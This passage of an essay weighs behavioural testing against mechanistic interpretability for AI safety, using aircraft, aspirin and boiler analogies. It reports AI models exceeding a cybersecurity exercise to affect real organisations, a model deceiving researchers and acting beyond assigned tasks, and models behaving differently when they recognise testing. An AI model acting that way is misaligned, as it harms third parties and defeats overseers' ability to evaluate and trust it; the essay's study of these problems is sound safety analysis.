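A grimmer example comes from aviation. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers modified them to guard against every cause they considered likely. Flights resumed in March, and in April a second Comet broke up. Investigators then put a fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the fuselage split. The cause was metal fatigue, which the modifications had not addressed.

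A failure can sometimes be fixed without knowing its full cause, though. In the early 1980s, studies linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from viral infections. Doctors stopped recommending aspirin for these children and cases fell sharply, although nobody had worked out how the drug contributed. A behavioural rule was enough because parents had other medicines and no reason to get around the advice. Someone attacking a chatbot does have a reason to get around its rules, so the same kind of rule gives a chatbot much less protection.

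Even against attackers, the cause that matters may lie in training rather than in a circuit. A developer who keeps private text out of the training data prevents the model from memorising it, whatever prompt an attacker tries, and doesn't need to understand attention sinks to do so. The repair to the sink circuit, by contrast, left any memorised text in place. Security engineers also limit the damage an unexplained flaw can do, for example by denying the model access to a customer database so that it can't reveal the contents. The security argument is therefore a good reason to look for causes, but it supports mechanistic explanation mainly where the training cause is unknown or retraining is impractical.

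### Technologies that testing made safe

Engineers commonly reply that people have often used technology safely before they understood it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained its main effect in 1971. Surgeons have relied on general anaesthetics since the 1840s, though researchers still disagree about exactly how they cause unconsciousness. Boiler makers learned to test each new boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure well above its working level, which required no theory of how cracks grow.

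*The limited upside of interpretability* gives a theoretical version of this reply. The best way to predict what a complex agent will do may be to run it in the exact environment where people will use it, because no analysis of its internal parts is likely to be quicker.

Matching the exact environment is hard even for aircraft. De Havilland tested part of a Comet fuselage for fatigue, and it lasted about 18,000 pressure cycles. The two aircraft that broke up had made only about 1,300 and 900 pressurised flights. Before the fatigue test, engineers had put the same fuselage section under twice its normal pressure, which strengthened the metal at its weakest points. This made the section tougher than the aircraft in service, so the test greatly overestimated how long they would last.

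Testing has worked best where one result covers many untested cases. A boiler that withstands twice its working pressure will also withstand normal pressure, at least while it is new. Inputs to a language model have no scale of difficulty comparable to pressure. A model can resist an elaborate jailbreak and still fail on an odd but simple request, or on a rewording of a question it had safely refused.

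Unlike metal and medicines, models may also behave differently because someone is testing them. A recent dispute between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, shows why this matters. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with access to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being evaluated. These explanations predict different behaviour in real use, but repeating the test can't distinguish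 them because both predict good behaviour there.

Older technologies also caused many accidents. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people before codes and inspections became standard, and aspirin had been on sale for about 80 years before anyone linked it to Reye's syndrome. Societies could learn from these accidents because most were local and the products changed slowly. A flaw in a language model is present in every copy, and the developer may replace the model within months, before users have built up much of a record.

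The analogy is much better for narrow uses. Suppose a company uses a model to sort invoices into five categories, and its software rejects any other output. The company can test the model on a random sample of its own invoices, nobody gains much by deceiving the model, and a clerk can correct mistakes. In some ways, models are even easier to test than aircraft, because a developer can run millions of trials on identical copies without destroying anything. For uses like invoice sorting, testing with statistical bounds may be enough. It is far less adequate for an agent that acts on its own across the internet, meets hostile users and can take irreversible actions.

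### How developers argue for safety now

Anthropic's case that its current models are safe doesn't depend on a full account of how they work. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that Anthropic is "very unlikely" to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally.

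Anthropic supports the second of these claims with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately adversarial training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. It rates severe hidden misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these four grounds alone, and as "very unlikely" on all of them together. As with layers of defence, combining the evidence strengthens the case only to the extent that the four grounds don't share a weakness. Models that recognise when they are being tested could undermine both the assessment of the current models and the reassuring experience with earlier ones. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its report, along with the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly as models grow.

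*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on this risk in October, in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

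METR had relied on similar reasoning before. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, METR thought the model could in theory reason in misaligned ways that the evaluations didn't make obvious, but considered this unlikely given experience with earlier models and the model's limited capabilities. In March 2026, reviewing the report on Opus 4.6, METR warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment.

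If a model can't cause a catastrophe, nobody has to explain its motives to rule one out. But this argument from limited capability gets weaker as models become more capable, and its premise may already be less secure. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

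OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that behavioural tests can give a developer enough reason to withhold a model, even without an explanation of why it misbehaves. The company had planned to launch the model in October 2026. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it fell short on safety. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

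A developer deciding whether to trust the next version of a model needs to know why the earlier version failed. If the developer retrains the model until it passes the tests that the earlier version failed, the training may have removed the fault or may only have taught the model to pass. Cotra makes this point about alignment benchmarks and adds that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control.

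Anthropic's interpretability team now wants to do similar work. Lindsey's reasons for the new priorities are that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that several recent incidents have required someone to work out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team now emphasises finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and has begun to study models at several levels of abstraction, which brings it closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. Most of these investigations begin only after a model has misbehaved, which is too late to give the early warning that Amodei wanted. They could still help a developer tell whether retraining has removed a fault or only hidden it.
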